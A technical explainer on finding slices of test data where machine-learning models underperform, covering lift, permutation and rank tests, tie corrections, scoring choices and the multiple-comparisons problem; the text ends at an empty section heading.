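# Finding slices of test data where a model underperforms: tests for error-causing features and the problem of many comparisons

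## What a slice is and what a test of one needs

Slice finding is the search for groups of test examples on which a machine-learning model does worse than on the rest. Developers usually summarize a model's performance in one number, such as accuracy, the share of test examples it gets right. A slice search examines the individual results behind that number to find where errors are concentrated. *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes that the idea applies to both image classification and question answering.

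Graliński, Wróblewska and colleagues (2019), in *GEval*, examined a classifier that labels tweets as positive or negative. It was right on 86% of all the tweets but on only 74% of those containing the word "though". They attribute the lower accuracy to grammar, because "though" joins clauses with opposing sentiments (a made-up example is "the food was cold, though I'd go back") and a classifier has to work out which clause determines the sentiment of the whole tweet.

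The overall figure hides this because rare inputs carry little weight in it. If a fraction *s* of the tweets contain "though", then

overall accuracy = *s* × (accuracy with "though") + (1 − *s*) × (accuracy without it).

Suppose *s*, the share of "though" tweets, is 2%. A model that does 12 points worse on those tweets than on the others loses 0.24 points of overall accuracy, which is too small a drop to notice. Even a model that got every "though" tweet wrong would lose less than 2 points.

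Gains on some slices can also cancel losses on others. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on DROP, a reading test whose questions often require counting or arithmetic. Their overall accuracies differed by 0.7 points, so a team that looked only at the totals would have seen no reason to hesitate over the upgrade. But GPT-5.4 was better at picking out people and places, worse at counting touchdowns, and 41.2 points worse at computations with large numbers.

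### Items, features and lift

An *item* is one test example, with its input, the expected output and the model's output. The *item score* measures how well the model did on that item. For accuracy, it is 1 or 0. A *feature* is a property that an item has or lacks, such as containing the word "though" or having "positive" as its expected answer. A *slice* is all the items that share a feature or a combination of features, and its *support* is the number of items in it. Other writers call a slice a subgroup, subpopulation or stratum.

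*Lift* is the error rate inside the slice minus the error rate outside it. For example, in *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, 160 questions about documents full of linked tables. It got 58 wrong, an error rate of 36%. The error rate was 65% on questions that needed a long chain of lookups from table to table and 7.5% on the others. The lift is therefore 57.5 percentage points, and the overall error rate is far from the rate in either group.

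Some papers compare a slice with the whole test set instead of with the items outside it. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* does this, and the figures of 74% and 86% above are also from such a comparison. The choice hardly matters for a rare feature but matters a lot for a common one. Few tweets contain "though", so those without it must score only slightly above 86%, and the lift is a little over 12 points. Half of the table questions needed the long chain, so the gap between their error rate and the overall one is only about 29 points, half the lift.

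### Dealing the feature out again

A feature unrelated to the errors will still almost never show a lift of exactly zero, because the examples containing some words will have a higher error rate by chance. So for any observed lift, we need to know how easily chance alone could have produced it.

The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that the feature has no association with the item scores. The *p-value* is the probability, under that assumption, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. A *permutation test* gets this probability by shuffling the scores among the items and counting how often the difference is at least that large.

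In an invented example, a classifier labels twelve film reviews and gets reviews 1, 2, 4 and 9 wrong. The slice is reviews 1 to 4, the only ones that contain the word "not". The error rate is 75% inside the slice (three of four) and 12.5% outside it (one of eight), so the lift, the difference between the two rates, is 62.5 percentage points.

We can keep the four errors where they are, randomly reassign the four "not" labels among the twelve reviews, and recompute the lift. If "not" has no bearing on the errors, the actual arrangement of labels is as likely as any other. There are 495 possible arrangements, distributed as follows.

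| Errors among the four labelled reviews | Error rate inside | Error rate outside | Lift (points) | Number of deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | −50 | 70 |
| 1 | 25% | 37.5% | −12.5 | 224 |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | +25 | 168 |
| 3 | 75% | 12.5% | +62.5 | 32 |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | +100 | 1 |

A lift of 62.5 points or more occurs in 33 of the 495 deals, so luck alone would produce an apparent weakness this large one time in fifteen (p = 0.067). The two-sided p-value is the same, because the largest gap in the other direction is only 50 points.

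The last column comes from a formula. With *N* items, *E* errors and *m* labels, the chance that a random deal covers exactly *a* of the errors is

C(*E*, *a*) × C(*N* − *E*, *m* − *a*) / C(*N*, *m*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things out of *n*. For three errors this gives 4 × 8 / 495. Repantis and colleagues compute their exact p-values in this way, adding up the chances of every outcome at least as extreme as the real one.

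The method is old, and *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2019) revisits two examples of it by the statistician Ronald Fisher. In the first, a woman tastes eight cups of tea and has to say which four had the milk poured first. There are 70 ways to pick four cups, so someone who is guessing has a 1 in 70 chance of getting all four right. In the second, a thought experiment from 1936, Fisher shuffles the heights of 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen between the two groups and checks whether the real difference in average height is larger than most of the shuffled ones. Hemerik and Goeman stress that the two tests rely on different reasoning. The tea test relies on the experimenter setting the order of the cups at random. Nobody assigns nationality, so the height test relies on how the men were sampled.

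A slice test compares groups that already exist, as in the comparison of Englishmen and Frenchmen. Nobody assigned the word "though" to tweets at random, so a small p-value is a sign of association but doesn't establish the cause. The shuffle also assumes that the items are interchangeable draws. Ten near-copies of one tweet would violate that assumption, because they share their words and probably the error too.

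A real test set has too many possible arrangements to list: 50 labels can be assigned to 1,000 items in about 10^85 ways. A program therefore draws thousands of shuffles at random and computes the fraction that match or beat the real lift. If none does, the fraction is zero, but the p-value can't be zero because the real arrangement is itself one of the possible ones. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) finds that many software packages return such zeros, and that published p-values are typically too small by about 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of shuffles. The usual remedy is to count the real arrangement as one more shuffle, so if none of 999 shuffles reaches the real lift, the p-value is 1/1,000.

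People often misread p-values. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 misreadings of these and related statistics. The p-value of 0.067 for "not" doesn't mean that the word has a 6.7% chance of being harmless, because the calculation assumes that it is harmless. A large p-value wouldn't show that the word is harmless either. It would mean only that the data are unremarkable under the null hypothesis, and they may be just as unremarkable if the weakness is real.

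### How surprising and how large

*Effect size* is how large a difference is. For a slice, lift is the natural measure. The p-value measures how surprising the difference would be by chance, and it depends on the number of items as well as the lift, so it cannot replace the lift.

Doubling every count in the film-review example gives 24 reviews, eight of them with "not", and six errors among those eight and two among the other sixteen. The lift is still 62.5 points, but the p-value drops from 0.067 to 0.005. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* gives a more extreme example, comparing two groups with averages of 10 and 12 and the same spread throughout. With three measurements in each group the p-value is 0.65, and with 300 in each it is 0.000001.

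The p-value depends on the number of items as well as the size of the lift. Suppose half the items in a test set of a million contain some common word, and the error rate is 14.3% where the word occurs and 14.0% where it does not. The lift is only 0.3 points, but the p-value is about 0.00002. In a test set of 1,000 items with 140 errors, a word might occur in just two items, one of which the model got wrong. The lift is then 36 points, but any two items picked at random have a 26% chance of including at least one error, so the p-value is 0.26 and the lift is very weak evidence that the model does worse on items with that word.

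*Addressing threats to validity in large dataset research* (Yoo and Ioannidis, 2026) discusses the first of these problems in medicine, where databases now hold millions of patients. Common test statistics grow roughly with the square root of the sample size, so with enough data almost any departure from the null hypothesis becomes "significant". The paper suggests asking whether an effect in such data is "worth finding". The same question applies to a slice in a very large test set.

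Ordinary test sets contain both kinds of feature. In the tweet data, the classifier was right on 79% of the 72 tweets containing "reading" and on 81% of the 767 containing "know". Accuracy is slightly lower for "reading", but its p-value is 0.14, while that of "know" is 0.00025, and Graliński and colleagues advise a developer to look at "know" first. This is sensible, because "know" affects ten times as many tweets and is much less likely to be a fluke. But a developer would also want to see a rare feature with an abrupt drop, which is a reason to consider the lift and the support along with the p-value.

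### What the analysis needs

The calculations above used only the inputs, the expected outputs, the model's actual outputs, a rule for scoring each item and a list of features to try. Graliński and colleagues call their approach "no-box" debugging because it neither examines the model's internals, as white-box methods do, nor runs the model again on chosen inputs, as black-box methods do. They contrast it with LIME, a black-box method that removes words from an input and measures how the output changes. LIME took about 14 seconds per item in their tests, while their own tool processed very large datasets in minutes.

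Anyone with a saved file of results can do the analysis, even for a model they can no longer run. In *EvalRx*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) build a system that diagnoses and repairs models, starting from such a file. Each row covers one case and holds the input, the reference answer, the response, a mark for right or wrong, and any permitted background data. They freeze this table before the analysis begins. The analysis is vulnerable to wrong reference answers, which cause correct responses to count as errors, so a slice can look weak because of a fault in the test set.

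Developers use slice results to decide what training data to add and whether a new version is fit to release, and hospitals can use them to decide whether to adopt a model. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a children's hospital, which should probably refuse a diagnostic model that does worse on younger patients. It also describes models for detecting collapsed lungs that relied on seeing a chest drain, a device used in treatment, and so often missed the condition in X-rays without one. Slice results also have a legal use, because *Article 13* of the EU's AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state, "when appropriate", how it performs on specific groups of people.

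### Thousands of features at once

Each p-value so far has come from testing one feature, such as the word "though", as if someone had suspected it in advance. A search instead tests every word and every pair of neighbouring words in the test set's inputs, expected outputs and actual outputs. That soon makes thousands of tests, and the developer looks at the top of the sorted list.

The features at the top of a sorted list are there partly because the model is bad at them and partly by chance. Greenland and colleagues stress that interpreting a p-value requires assuming, among much else, that nobody selected it for being small, and picking from the top of a sorted list breaks that assumption. Using the same numbers to find a pattern and to measure its strength tends to overstate the strength, a problem Repantis and colleagues call "measurement under selection". The 41.2-point drop on large-number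 computations may also be somewhat overstated, because it is the largest of several gaps that Chen and colleagues compared. Liu and colleagues expect any workflow that searches many slices to turn up appealing patterns that later fail a test fixed in advance.

With the twelve film reviews, one deal in fifteen gave a lift of 62.5 points or more. So if we test fifteen words that have nothing to do with the errors, each occurring in four of the reviews, on average one of them will have a lift at least as large as that of "not".

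## Choosing the item scores and the candidate features

A developer who sets up a slice search has to decide how to score each item and which features to test. The search cannot find errors that the score does not measure, or weaknesses that none of the tested features describe.

### Right or wrong, log loss and partial credit

Scoring each answer as 1 or 0 is easy to understand, but it ignores how much probability the model gave to the right class. *Model Slicing for Responsible AI* (Godfrey, Golab and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models that assign the right class probabilities of 90% and 75%. Both are right, so both score 1. *Log loss* tells them apart. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right class, so it is 0.11 at 90%, 0.29 at 75% and 4.6 at 1%. Lower is better, so Graliński and colleagues flip the sign of such losses to make a higher item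 score always mean a better result.

Log loss can reveal a slice where a model is still correct but less confident. Suppose a two-class classifier assigns the correct class a probability of 95% on most film reviews but only 60% on reviews with a double negative. Accuracy is 100% in both groups and the lift is zero, but the average log loss rises from 0.05 to 0.51. This difference matters much more to a team that uses the probabilities, for example to send doubtful cases to a person, than to one that uses only the labels. Log loss requires probabilities, which many saved result files lack. It also has no upper limit, so one very confident mistake can dominate the average of a small slice. A rank test avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

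Many tasks allow partial credit. In object detection, a common score is the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. In question answering, it is often *token F1*, which measures how many words the model's answer shares with the reference answer. A developer can use the graded score directly or set a cutoff. Repantis and colleagues set one for MuSiQue, a set of questions that need facts from several paragraphs. They ignored case, articles and punctuation, and accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer plus at most three extra words, or if its token F1 was at least 0.8. If they had required an exact match, "in Paris" would be an error where the reference is "Paris", and any feature that leads a model to write fuller answers would look like a weakness.

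Some metrics make sense only for a whole test set. For each length from one to four words, BLEU, a common score for machine translation, computes the fraction of a translation's word sequences that also occur in a reference translation. The score is the geometric mean of the four fractions, with a penalty for translations that are too short. If the reference is "the cat is sleeping on the old sofa" and the model writes "the cat sleeps on the old couch", the fractions are 5/7, 3/6, 1/5 and 0/4. Because one fraction is zero, the geometric mean is zero, and this good translation gets the same score as gibberish. The problem disappears over a whole test set because BLEU adds up the counts from all the sentences before computing the fractions.

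Graliński and colleagues therefore advise against using BLEU to compare single sentences and suggest Google's GLEU instead. GLEU pools the runs of all four lengths, computes the share of the translation's runs that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's runs that occur in the translation, and takes the smaller of the two. In the example, 9 runs match, out of 22 in the translation and 26 in the reference, so the score is 9/26, or 0.35.

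Even so, sentence-level BLEU can be informative enough for a search. The same researchers compared two German-to-English systems, using the difference between their BLEU scores on each sentence as the item score. The system with the better overall score did worse on the 31 sentences whose reference translation contained "euros", because it translated euros as pounds.

### Repeated answers and model graders

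A language model can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so a single run gives a noisy item score. Averaging several runs reduces the noise. If the model answers an item correctly with probability *p*, which varies from item to item, then the variance of the average score over *m* items with *k* answers each is

[Var(*p*) + mean of *p*(1 − *p*) / *k*] / *m*.

The first term comes from differences in difficulty between items, and the second from randomness in individual answers. Suppose *p* is 0.9 for half the items and 0.5 for the rest. Then Var(*p*) is 0.04 and the mean of *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.17. For a slice of 50 items, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) is 6.5 points with one answer per item and 3.4 points with ten. With unlimited answers it would still be 2.8 points, because only more items can average out the differences between items,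 so a search should count ten answers to each of 50 questions as 50 items. If it counted them as 500, it would treat ten answers to one hard question as separate pieces of evidence, and its p-values would be much too small.

When the answers are free text, developers often have another language model grade them. The grader also makes mistakes, and it may make more on some items than on others. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly in both English and Welsh, and the grader rejects 5% of the correct English answers and 25% of the correct Welsh ones. If it never accepts a wrong answer, the apparent error rate is 24% in English and 40% in Welsh. The 16-point lift comes entirely from the grader's mistakes. More data would only make the p-value smaller, but a person can catch the problem by grading a sample of answers from inside and outside the slice.

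Human graders can cause the same problem. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. On a group of requests about communication in sensitive contexts, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 ranked below much weaker models such as Alpaca 13B. Many of the requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. Faulty reference answers can also cause problems. *SEAL* (Rajani, Liang and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that finds and names groups of errors. Some of the groups it found, with names like "terrible food", were reviews that the classifier had classified correctly but the dataset had mislabelled.

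### Words, shapes and labels

Graliński and colleagues' tool can test single words, pairs of neighbouring words, and *word shapes*, which are patterns such as a two-digit number or a word in capitals. A shape groups words that are too rare to test one by one. A system that finds names in news text had an F1 score of 0.92 overall but 0.83 on the 399 sentences that combined a word in capitals with a punctuation mark.

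A feature can also join a word with the true label. These examples come from the tweet classifier, which had an overall accuracy of 86%:

| Feature | Tweets | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| contains "which" | 98 | 71% |
| contains "no idea" | 21 | 48% |
| positive tweet containing "not" | 395 | 71% |
| positive tweet containing "sad" | 13 | 38% |
| negative tweet containing "you" | 958 | 77% |
| negative tweet containing "haha" | 73 | 63% |

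Joined features are useful because a word can push a classifier towards one label. If "not" makes the classifier more likely to predict negative, it will do badly on positive tweets with "not" and well on negative ones. Suppose the test set also had 1,000 negative tweets with "not" and the classifier got 92% of them right. Its accuracy on all tweets with "not" would then be 86%, the same as its overall accuracy, so a search that used only single words would miss the problem.

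Features of the model's output point to answers that a user should distrust. The name-finding system scored only 0.29 on the 45 sentences where it labeled the first two words "miscellaneous". A developer can act on this for new inputs, because the output is available even when the true label isn't. Features that combine the true label with the model's label are less helpful. "True label positive, output negative" has an error rate of 100% by definition, so it describes a type of error but not when it occurs.

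### Numbers and metadata

Other features start as numbers. In *Text Characterization Toolkit*, Simig, Wang and colleagues (2022) compute 61 properties of a text, including its length, the variety of its vocabulary and how concrete its words are. They found that one system's translation quality varied with the number of sentences in the input, and that splitting the text into sentences before translation fixed this. Test sets may also come with metadata, such as a question's topic or the number of steps needed to answer it.

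Repantis and colleagues turn a number into a yes/no feature by splitting it at the median. For example, a question is "long" if it has more words than the median question in the discovery set, the part of the data used to find slices. They apply the same cutoff to the holdout set, the separate items used to check those slices. For a category such as topic, they make one feature for each value.

Splitting at the median puts about half the items on each side and keeps the developer from choosing a flattering cutoff, but it dilutes a weakness at the extremes. If the error rate is 40% on the longest 5% of questions and 10% on all the others, the lift is 30 points with a cutoff at the top 5% but only 3 points with a cutoff at the median. A developer who suspects such a weakness can add the second cutoff to the list in advance. Trying every cutoff and keeping the best one would amount to many tests,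 and the developer would have to count them all.

### Attributes proposed by a language model

Questions that need trigonometry may not share any words, and images have no words, so a language model can supply the features in both cases.

In the method of Zeng and colleagues, each candidate is a capability. A language model describes the skill that each item requires without mentioning the item's specific content. A program groups similar descriptions and repeatedly splits the groups to form a tree, and the language model summarises each branch. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, solved 75.1% of the MATH benchmark problems about counting combinations and arrangements, and 49.1% of those about analysing geometry with trigonometry. Because the tree offers candidates at several levels of detail, a search can report a narrow weakness in trigonometry without labelling all of geometry as weak.

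*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses combinations of visual tags as candidate features. A model that handles both images and text compares pairs of images and lists attributes that differ between them, such as pose or background clutter. It also suggests attributes that might make the task hard. It then gives every image one tag per attribute, such as "lying down" for pose. Tagging 10,000 images takes about half an hour with 50 requests running at a time, and the developer can reuse the tags for every model tested on that dataset.

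Chen, Zhao and Xu argue that a few wrong tags hardly affect a slice's average. That is reasonable if the tagging mistakes are unrelated to the errors of the model under test. If a fifth of the images in a slice don't belong there, a true lift of 30 points then shrinks to about 24. But a blurred image may cause both the tagger and the classifier to make mistakes, and then the wrong tag adds errors to the slice that have nothing to do with the attribute.

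Yes/no tags also handle borderline cases poorly. In *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes conditions such as "bicycle lying on the ground", and a second model scores how well each image region matches, from 0 to 1. The score is the second model's probability of answering "yes" divided by its total probability of answering "yes" or "no".

### Features from inside a model

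A *sparse autoencoder* supplies features that nobody had to think of. It is a small neural network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which can be active at once. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on a news article classifier. For each token (a word or part of a word), it turned the classifier's 768 internal numbers into 6,144 features, of which eight were active. One feature responds to sports statistics. A feature's slice contains every article in which at least one token activates it, and users can rank the slices by error rate. Five doctoral students tried the tool. Some features had no clear meaning, and the short snippets it displayed were not always enough to tell whether the classifier or the dataset's label was wrong.

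The "at least one token" rule also favours long texts. An article of 50 tokens can activate up to 400 features and one of 10 tokens at most 80, so if a classifier does worse on long articles, many unrelated features will appear to mark weaknesses. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, reduce this effect by averaging the activation over the tokens. Their score for a feature is

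Σ *m*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *s*ᵢ,

where *m*ᵢ is the item score and *s*ᵢ the feature's average activation on item *i*. Items that activate the feature strongly therefore count for more. Their dictionary for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model has more than 45,000 features, but a language model judged only 4.9% to 34.5% of them relevant, depending on the benchmark. A weakness that matches nothing in the dictionary stays invisible.

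### Fixing the list before seeing the errors

Repantis and colleagues require the auditor to fix the rule that defines the features before looking at the errors in the discovery set. Words and metadata easily meet this condition. The capability tree and the visual tags do too, since neither uses the item scores. A ready-made autoencoder dictionary also meets it because, as *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) notes, training the autoencoder on an outside body of text has already generated the hypotheses.

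*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) starts from the errors instead. For one class of images, it takes the average internal representation of the correctly classified images and subtracts that of the misclassified ones. It then retrieves the captions or medical-report sentences that best match the difference, and a language model uses them to propose attributes on which the classifier may rely. The candidate slice is the images that lack the attribute. For collapsed lungs, the retrieved sentences mention chest tubes, so the slice is the X-rays of collapsed lungs without a chest tube. This method can reveal attributes that nobody would have listed. In an artificial dataset, it found that a classifier relied on a yellow box being to the left of a red one.

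Testing a proposed feature on the errors that suggested it is risky. Rajani and colleagues did this when they grouped the reviews with the highest loss, had GPT-3 name each group, and then measured accuracy on all the reviews in the same evaluation set that matched the name. One group, "waterfront business reviews", had 11 reviews and three errors, an accuracy of 72% against 95% overall. At an error rate of 5%, the chance of three or more errors in 11 reviews is 1.5%, which looks like fair evidence of a weakness.

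But if the dataset contained 300 topics with 11 reviews each, all unrelated to the errors, four or five topics would still have three or more errors by chance. A language model that is shown only the errors will tend to pick out those topics. The 1.5% is therefore misleading, and it is hard to correct because nobody knows how many topics the model could have named. A high error rate in a larger group is harder to attribute to chance. The 574 "club reviews" had about 57 errors where 29 would be expected, a gap of more than five standard errors.

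A comparison by Zeng and colleagues is consistent with this worry. In TextDiff, one of their baselines, a language model reads a sample of failures and successes and proposes weaknesses. The method then keeps the proposals with the lowest scores on the same set of items. On new items from two benchmarks, the models under test did worse on the weaknesses from the capability tree than on those from TextDiff. The methods also differ in other ways, so selection may explain only part of the gap.

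Reading errors is still a good way for a person or a language model to get ideas for features. Repantis and colleagues allow it if the errors come from items outside the discovery and holdout sets. With 2,000 items, a developer could set aside 400 for reading and test the resulting features on the other 1,600.

### Minimum support, duplicates and the length of the list

A feature that few items share cannot give convincing evidence, even if the model gets all of those items wrong. If the error rate is 14%, the chance that *m* randomly chosen items are all errors is about 0.14^*m*, which is 14% for one item, 2% for two and 0.005% for five. A search that runs thousands of tests may need a p-value below 0.00001 (0.001%), which a slice of five items could never reach. Dropping such features therefore loses nothing, and the list can still be fixed in advance because the number of items that share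 a feature does not depend on the scores.

Chen, Zhao and Xu set the minimum at 10 images. In the test with linked tables, Repantis and colleagues required eight items with the feature and eight without it, in both the discovery set and the holdout set. Both groups need enough items because lift compares them. The researchers excluded one feature of the MuSiQue questions because 141 of the 150 questions had it, which left only nine for comparison. A higher minimum shortens the list but hides rare weaknesses. If a rare weakness would be serious, such as confusing two drug names, the developer needs to collect more items that test for it.

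Near-duplicate features are another problem. In the translation test, "Euro" in the input and "euros" in the reference each occurred in 31 sentences, and both features led to the same fault. An earlier version of HiBug2 produced the age tags "young", "teens" and "12". If each covered eight images, all three would fall below a minimum of 10 images, though together they might cover 24. It therefore makes sense to merge such tags before the search, based on their meaning or how many items they share.

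Merging does not remove every overlap, so several reported slices may reflect one weakness. Chen, Zhao and Xu retrained a classifier on 20 images of white, sitting teddy bears. Accuracy on that slice rose from 50% to 87.5%. It also rose from 84.0% to 86.2% on overlapping slices, such as other white bears, but fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on slices with no overlap. This one small experiment suggests that errors on overlapping slices can share a cause.

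Even a cleaned-up list of features grows quickly when the search combines them. If 5,000 words each occur in enough items to test, they form about 12.5 million pairs (5,000 × 4,999 / 2) and almost 21 billion sets of three. Most of the pairs are too rare to test. In a test set of 10,000 items, two unrelated words that each occur in 50 items will share only 0.25 items on average. To share 10 items on average, each word would have to occur in about 316 items.

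## Testing one feature with a rank test

Given item scores and a list of features, GEval, a command-line tool by Graliński and colleagues, tests the features one by one. It ranks all the items from worst to best, then goes through them once and adds each item's rank to a running total for every feature the item has. Features that accompany bad outputs collect low ranks. The tool turns each total into a p-value and lists the features with the smallest p-values first. It is fast because it needs only one sort and one pass for any number of features.

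In the tool's documentation, Graliński and colleagues try it on a simple German-to-English translation system. The double quotation mark in the reference translation ranks first. The 346 sentences with this feature have an average GLEU score of 0.278, against about 0.31 for all sentences, and the p-value is 0.000009. A pair of single quotation marks in the system's own output ranks second and occurs in 348 sentences. Together, these results show that the software that tidied up the translations never produced a correct double quotation mark. Fixing this raised the BLEU score of the whole test set from 27.4 to 27.9. A person reading the worst translations would probably have missed the bug, because it lowered each affected sentence's score only a little and most of the worst translations were short headlines with other problems.

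### A two-by-two table for right and wrong answers

When the item score is 1 or 0, a *chi-squared test* is enough. It compares the number of errors in the slice with the number we would expect if the feature made no difference. The tweet classifier was wrong on 89 of the 343 tweets containing "though". If the test set has 20,000 tweets and the overall accuracy is 85.4%, the table looks like this, with the expected counts in brackets.

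| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| with "though" | 254 (292.9) | 89 (50.1) |
| without "though" | 16,822 (16,783.1) | 2,835 (2,873.9) |

For each cell, we square the difference between the actual and expected counts and divide by the expected count. The four results are 5.2, 30.1, 0.1 and 0.5. Most of the total comes from the surplus of errors in the slice, and the bottom row adds little because its expected counts are so large. Graliński and colleagues report a chi-squared value of 35.25 for "though", which matches the sum of the top row alone. Chance produces a value that high about 3 times in a billion.

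Squaring removes the sign, so a feature also gets a high value when the model does unusually well on it. A developer looking for weaknesses has to check that the lift is positive, or use a *one-sided* test, which counts only differences in the harmful direction.

### Ranks for graded scores

GEval uses the *Mann–Whitney test* (H. B. Mann and D. R. Whitney, 1947) for graded scores such as GLEU, which do not fit in a two-by-two table. The test ranks all the item scores together and compares the ranks inside the slice with those outside it, ignoring how far apart the scores are.

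Take eight invented translations, three of which should contain a quotation mark:

| Sentence | GLEU | Quotation mark | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | yes | 1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | yes | 2 |
| 3 | 0.20 | no | 3 |
| 4 | 0.30 | yes | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.30 | no | 4.5 |
| 6 | 0.40 | no | 6 |
| 7 | 0.50 | no | 7 |
| 8 | 0.60 | no | 8 |

Sentences 4 and 5 have the same score, so each gets the average of ranks 4 and 5, which is 4.5. This is the usual rule for ties. In an example from Minitab's *Methods and formulas for Mann-Whitney Test*, three equal values in fifth, sixth and seventh place all get rank 6.

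Let *m* be the number of items with the feature, *n* the number without it, and *R* the sum of the ranks in the slice. The test statistic is

*U* = *R* − *m*(*m* + 1)/2.

The subtracted term is the lowest rank sum that *m* items can have, so *U* is zero when the slice holds the *m* worst items. Here *R* is 1 + 2 + 4.5 = 7.5, and *U* is 7.5 − 6 = 1.5.

We can get the same number by comparing every sentence in the slice with every sentence outside it, which makes 3 × 5 = 15 pairs. The sentence in the slice scores higher in one pair (sentence 4 against sentence 3) and ties in another (sentence 4 against sentence 5). Counting the tie as half gives 1.5, and dividing by 15 gives 0.10. This is the chance that a random sentence in the slice outscores a random sentence outside it, counting ties as half. A feature that makes no difference would give about 0.5. LIMSWiki's *Mann-Whitney U test* recommends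 this fraction as a measure of effect size.

For right/wrong scores, the fraction equals 0.5 minus half the lift. A lift of 12 points, as for "though", gives 0.44.

Under the null hypothesis, *U* has an average of *mn*/2 and a variance of

(*mn*/12) × [*N* + 1 − Σ(*t*³ − *t*) / (*N*(*N* − 1))],

where *N* is the total number of items and *t* is the number of items that share a particular score. The sum is the *tie correction*. In the example the average is 7.5. One pair of tied scores makes the sum 2³ − 2 = 6, and the variance is 11.12 (without the correction it would be 11.25). The observed *U* is therefore 6 below average, which is 1.80 standard deviations. If we treat *U* as following a normal distribution, the one-sided p-value is 0.036.

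With eight items, we can also find the exact p-value by counting. There are 56 ways to choose three sentences out of eight, and three of those choices have a rank sum of 7.5 or less, so the exact p-value is 3/56, or 0.054. The normal curve gives a smaller p-value partly because it is smooth, while *U* changes in steps. To adjust for this, the Python library SciPy moves *U* half a unit towards the average before using the curve. This *continuity correction* raises the approximate p-value to 0.05.

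Because the test uses only the order of the scores, its result would be the same if sentence 8 had scored 0.99 instead of 0.60. This also means the test can miss rare but severe failures. Suppose a model produces gibberish for 1% of ordinary sentences and for 10 of the 100 sentences in a slice, and the other 90 are as good as usual. The chance that a sentence in the slice outscores one outside it falls only from 0.5 to 0.455, and the p-value is about 0.06. If the developer instead scored each translation 1 if it was readable and 0 if it wasn't, the p-value would be below 1 in 10 million. A test of averages, such as Welch's t-test, would also give the severe failures more weight than a rank test does.

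Graliński and colleagues describe the Mann–Whitney test as a counterpart of the *paired* t-test and list dependent samples among its conditions. This description is mistaken and fits the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two measurements of the same items. The Mann–Whitney test compares two separate groups, and *Class MannWhitneyUTest*, from the Java library Hipparchus, lists independence of all the observations as a precondition. The mistake didn't affect the tool, which computes *U* for separate groups, such as tweets with "though" and tweets without it, which have no natural pairing.

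### What ties do to right/wrong scores

Ties barely mattered in the eight-sentence example. With right/wrong scores they matter a great deal, because every item has one of only two scores. If the accuracy is *a*, then a share *a* of the items tie at the top and a share 1 − *a* tie at the bottom. In a large test set, the tie correction multiplies the variance by

1 − *a*³ − (1 − *a*)³ = 3*a*(1 − *a*).

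At an accuracy of 86% this is 0.36, so the true standard deviation of *U* is √0.36 = 0.60 times the uncorrected one. A program that leaves out the correction therefore reports a *z-value* (the distance from the average in standard deviations) that is only 60% of the correct value. This error grows as models improve, and at 99% accuracy the reported *z-value* is only 17% of the correct value.

GEval's ranking code, *implement ranking conduit*, correctly gives tied items their average rank. But an early version of GEval then computes the variance of *U* for words as *mn*(*N* + 1)/12, without correcting for ties. The published results for tweets fit this formula. For "know", Graliński and colleagues report a p-value of 0.00025 from the chi-squared test and 0.004 from the rank test. With the tie correction, the two tests are practically the same on right/wrong scores, so the one-sided rank test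 should have given about half of 0.00025.

The table below recalculates four of their p-values, assuming an overall accuracy of 86% and a test set much larger than any of the slices. The last column gives the exact *binomial* probability of getting at least that many errors if the model has a 14% chance of an error on each tweet.

| Feature | Tweets | Errors | Published | Rank test, no tie correction | Rank test, tie correction | Exact |
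|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "though" | 343 | 89 | 0.00004 | 0.00006 | 9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| "which" | 98 | 28 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |
| "wouldn't" | 38 | 12 | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.0009 | 0.004 |
| "no idea" | 21 | 11 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0000002 | 0.00004 |

The published figures are close to the uncorrected ones in every row. (The smallest p-values are very sensitive to the overall accuracy. At 85.4% the corrected figure for "though" would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹.)

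The omission does not change the order of a list of words, because it shrinks every z-value by the same factor. Graliński and colleagues use p-values only to order features, so they see no need to correct them for the number of tests. But a developer who compares the p-values with a fixed threshold will miss real weaknesses. The published p-value for "wouldn't" is barely below the usual threshold of 0.05, although the exact p-value is seven times smaller.

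The same mistake is easy to make with other software. Kölling (2012), in the mailing list question *stats.ranksums vs. stats.mannwhitneyu*, pointed out that SciPy had two functions for this test, only one of which handled ties. A quick check is to run the program on right/wrong scores and compare its two-sided p-value with the one from a chi-squared test. They should nearly agree.

### Small slices and the normal curve

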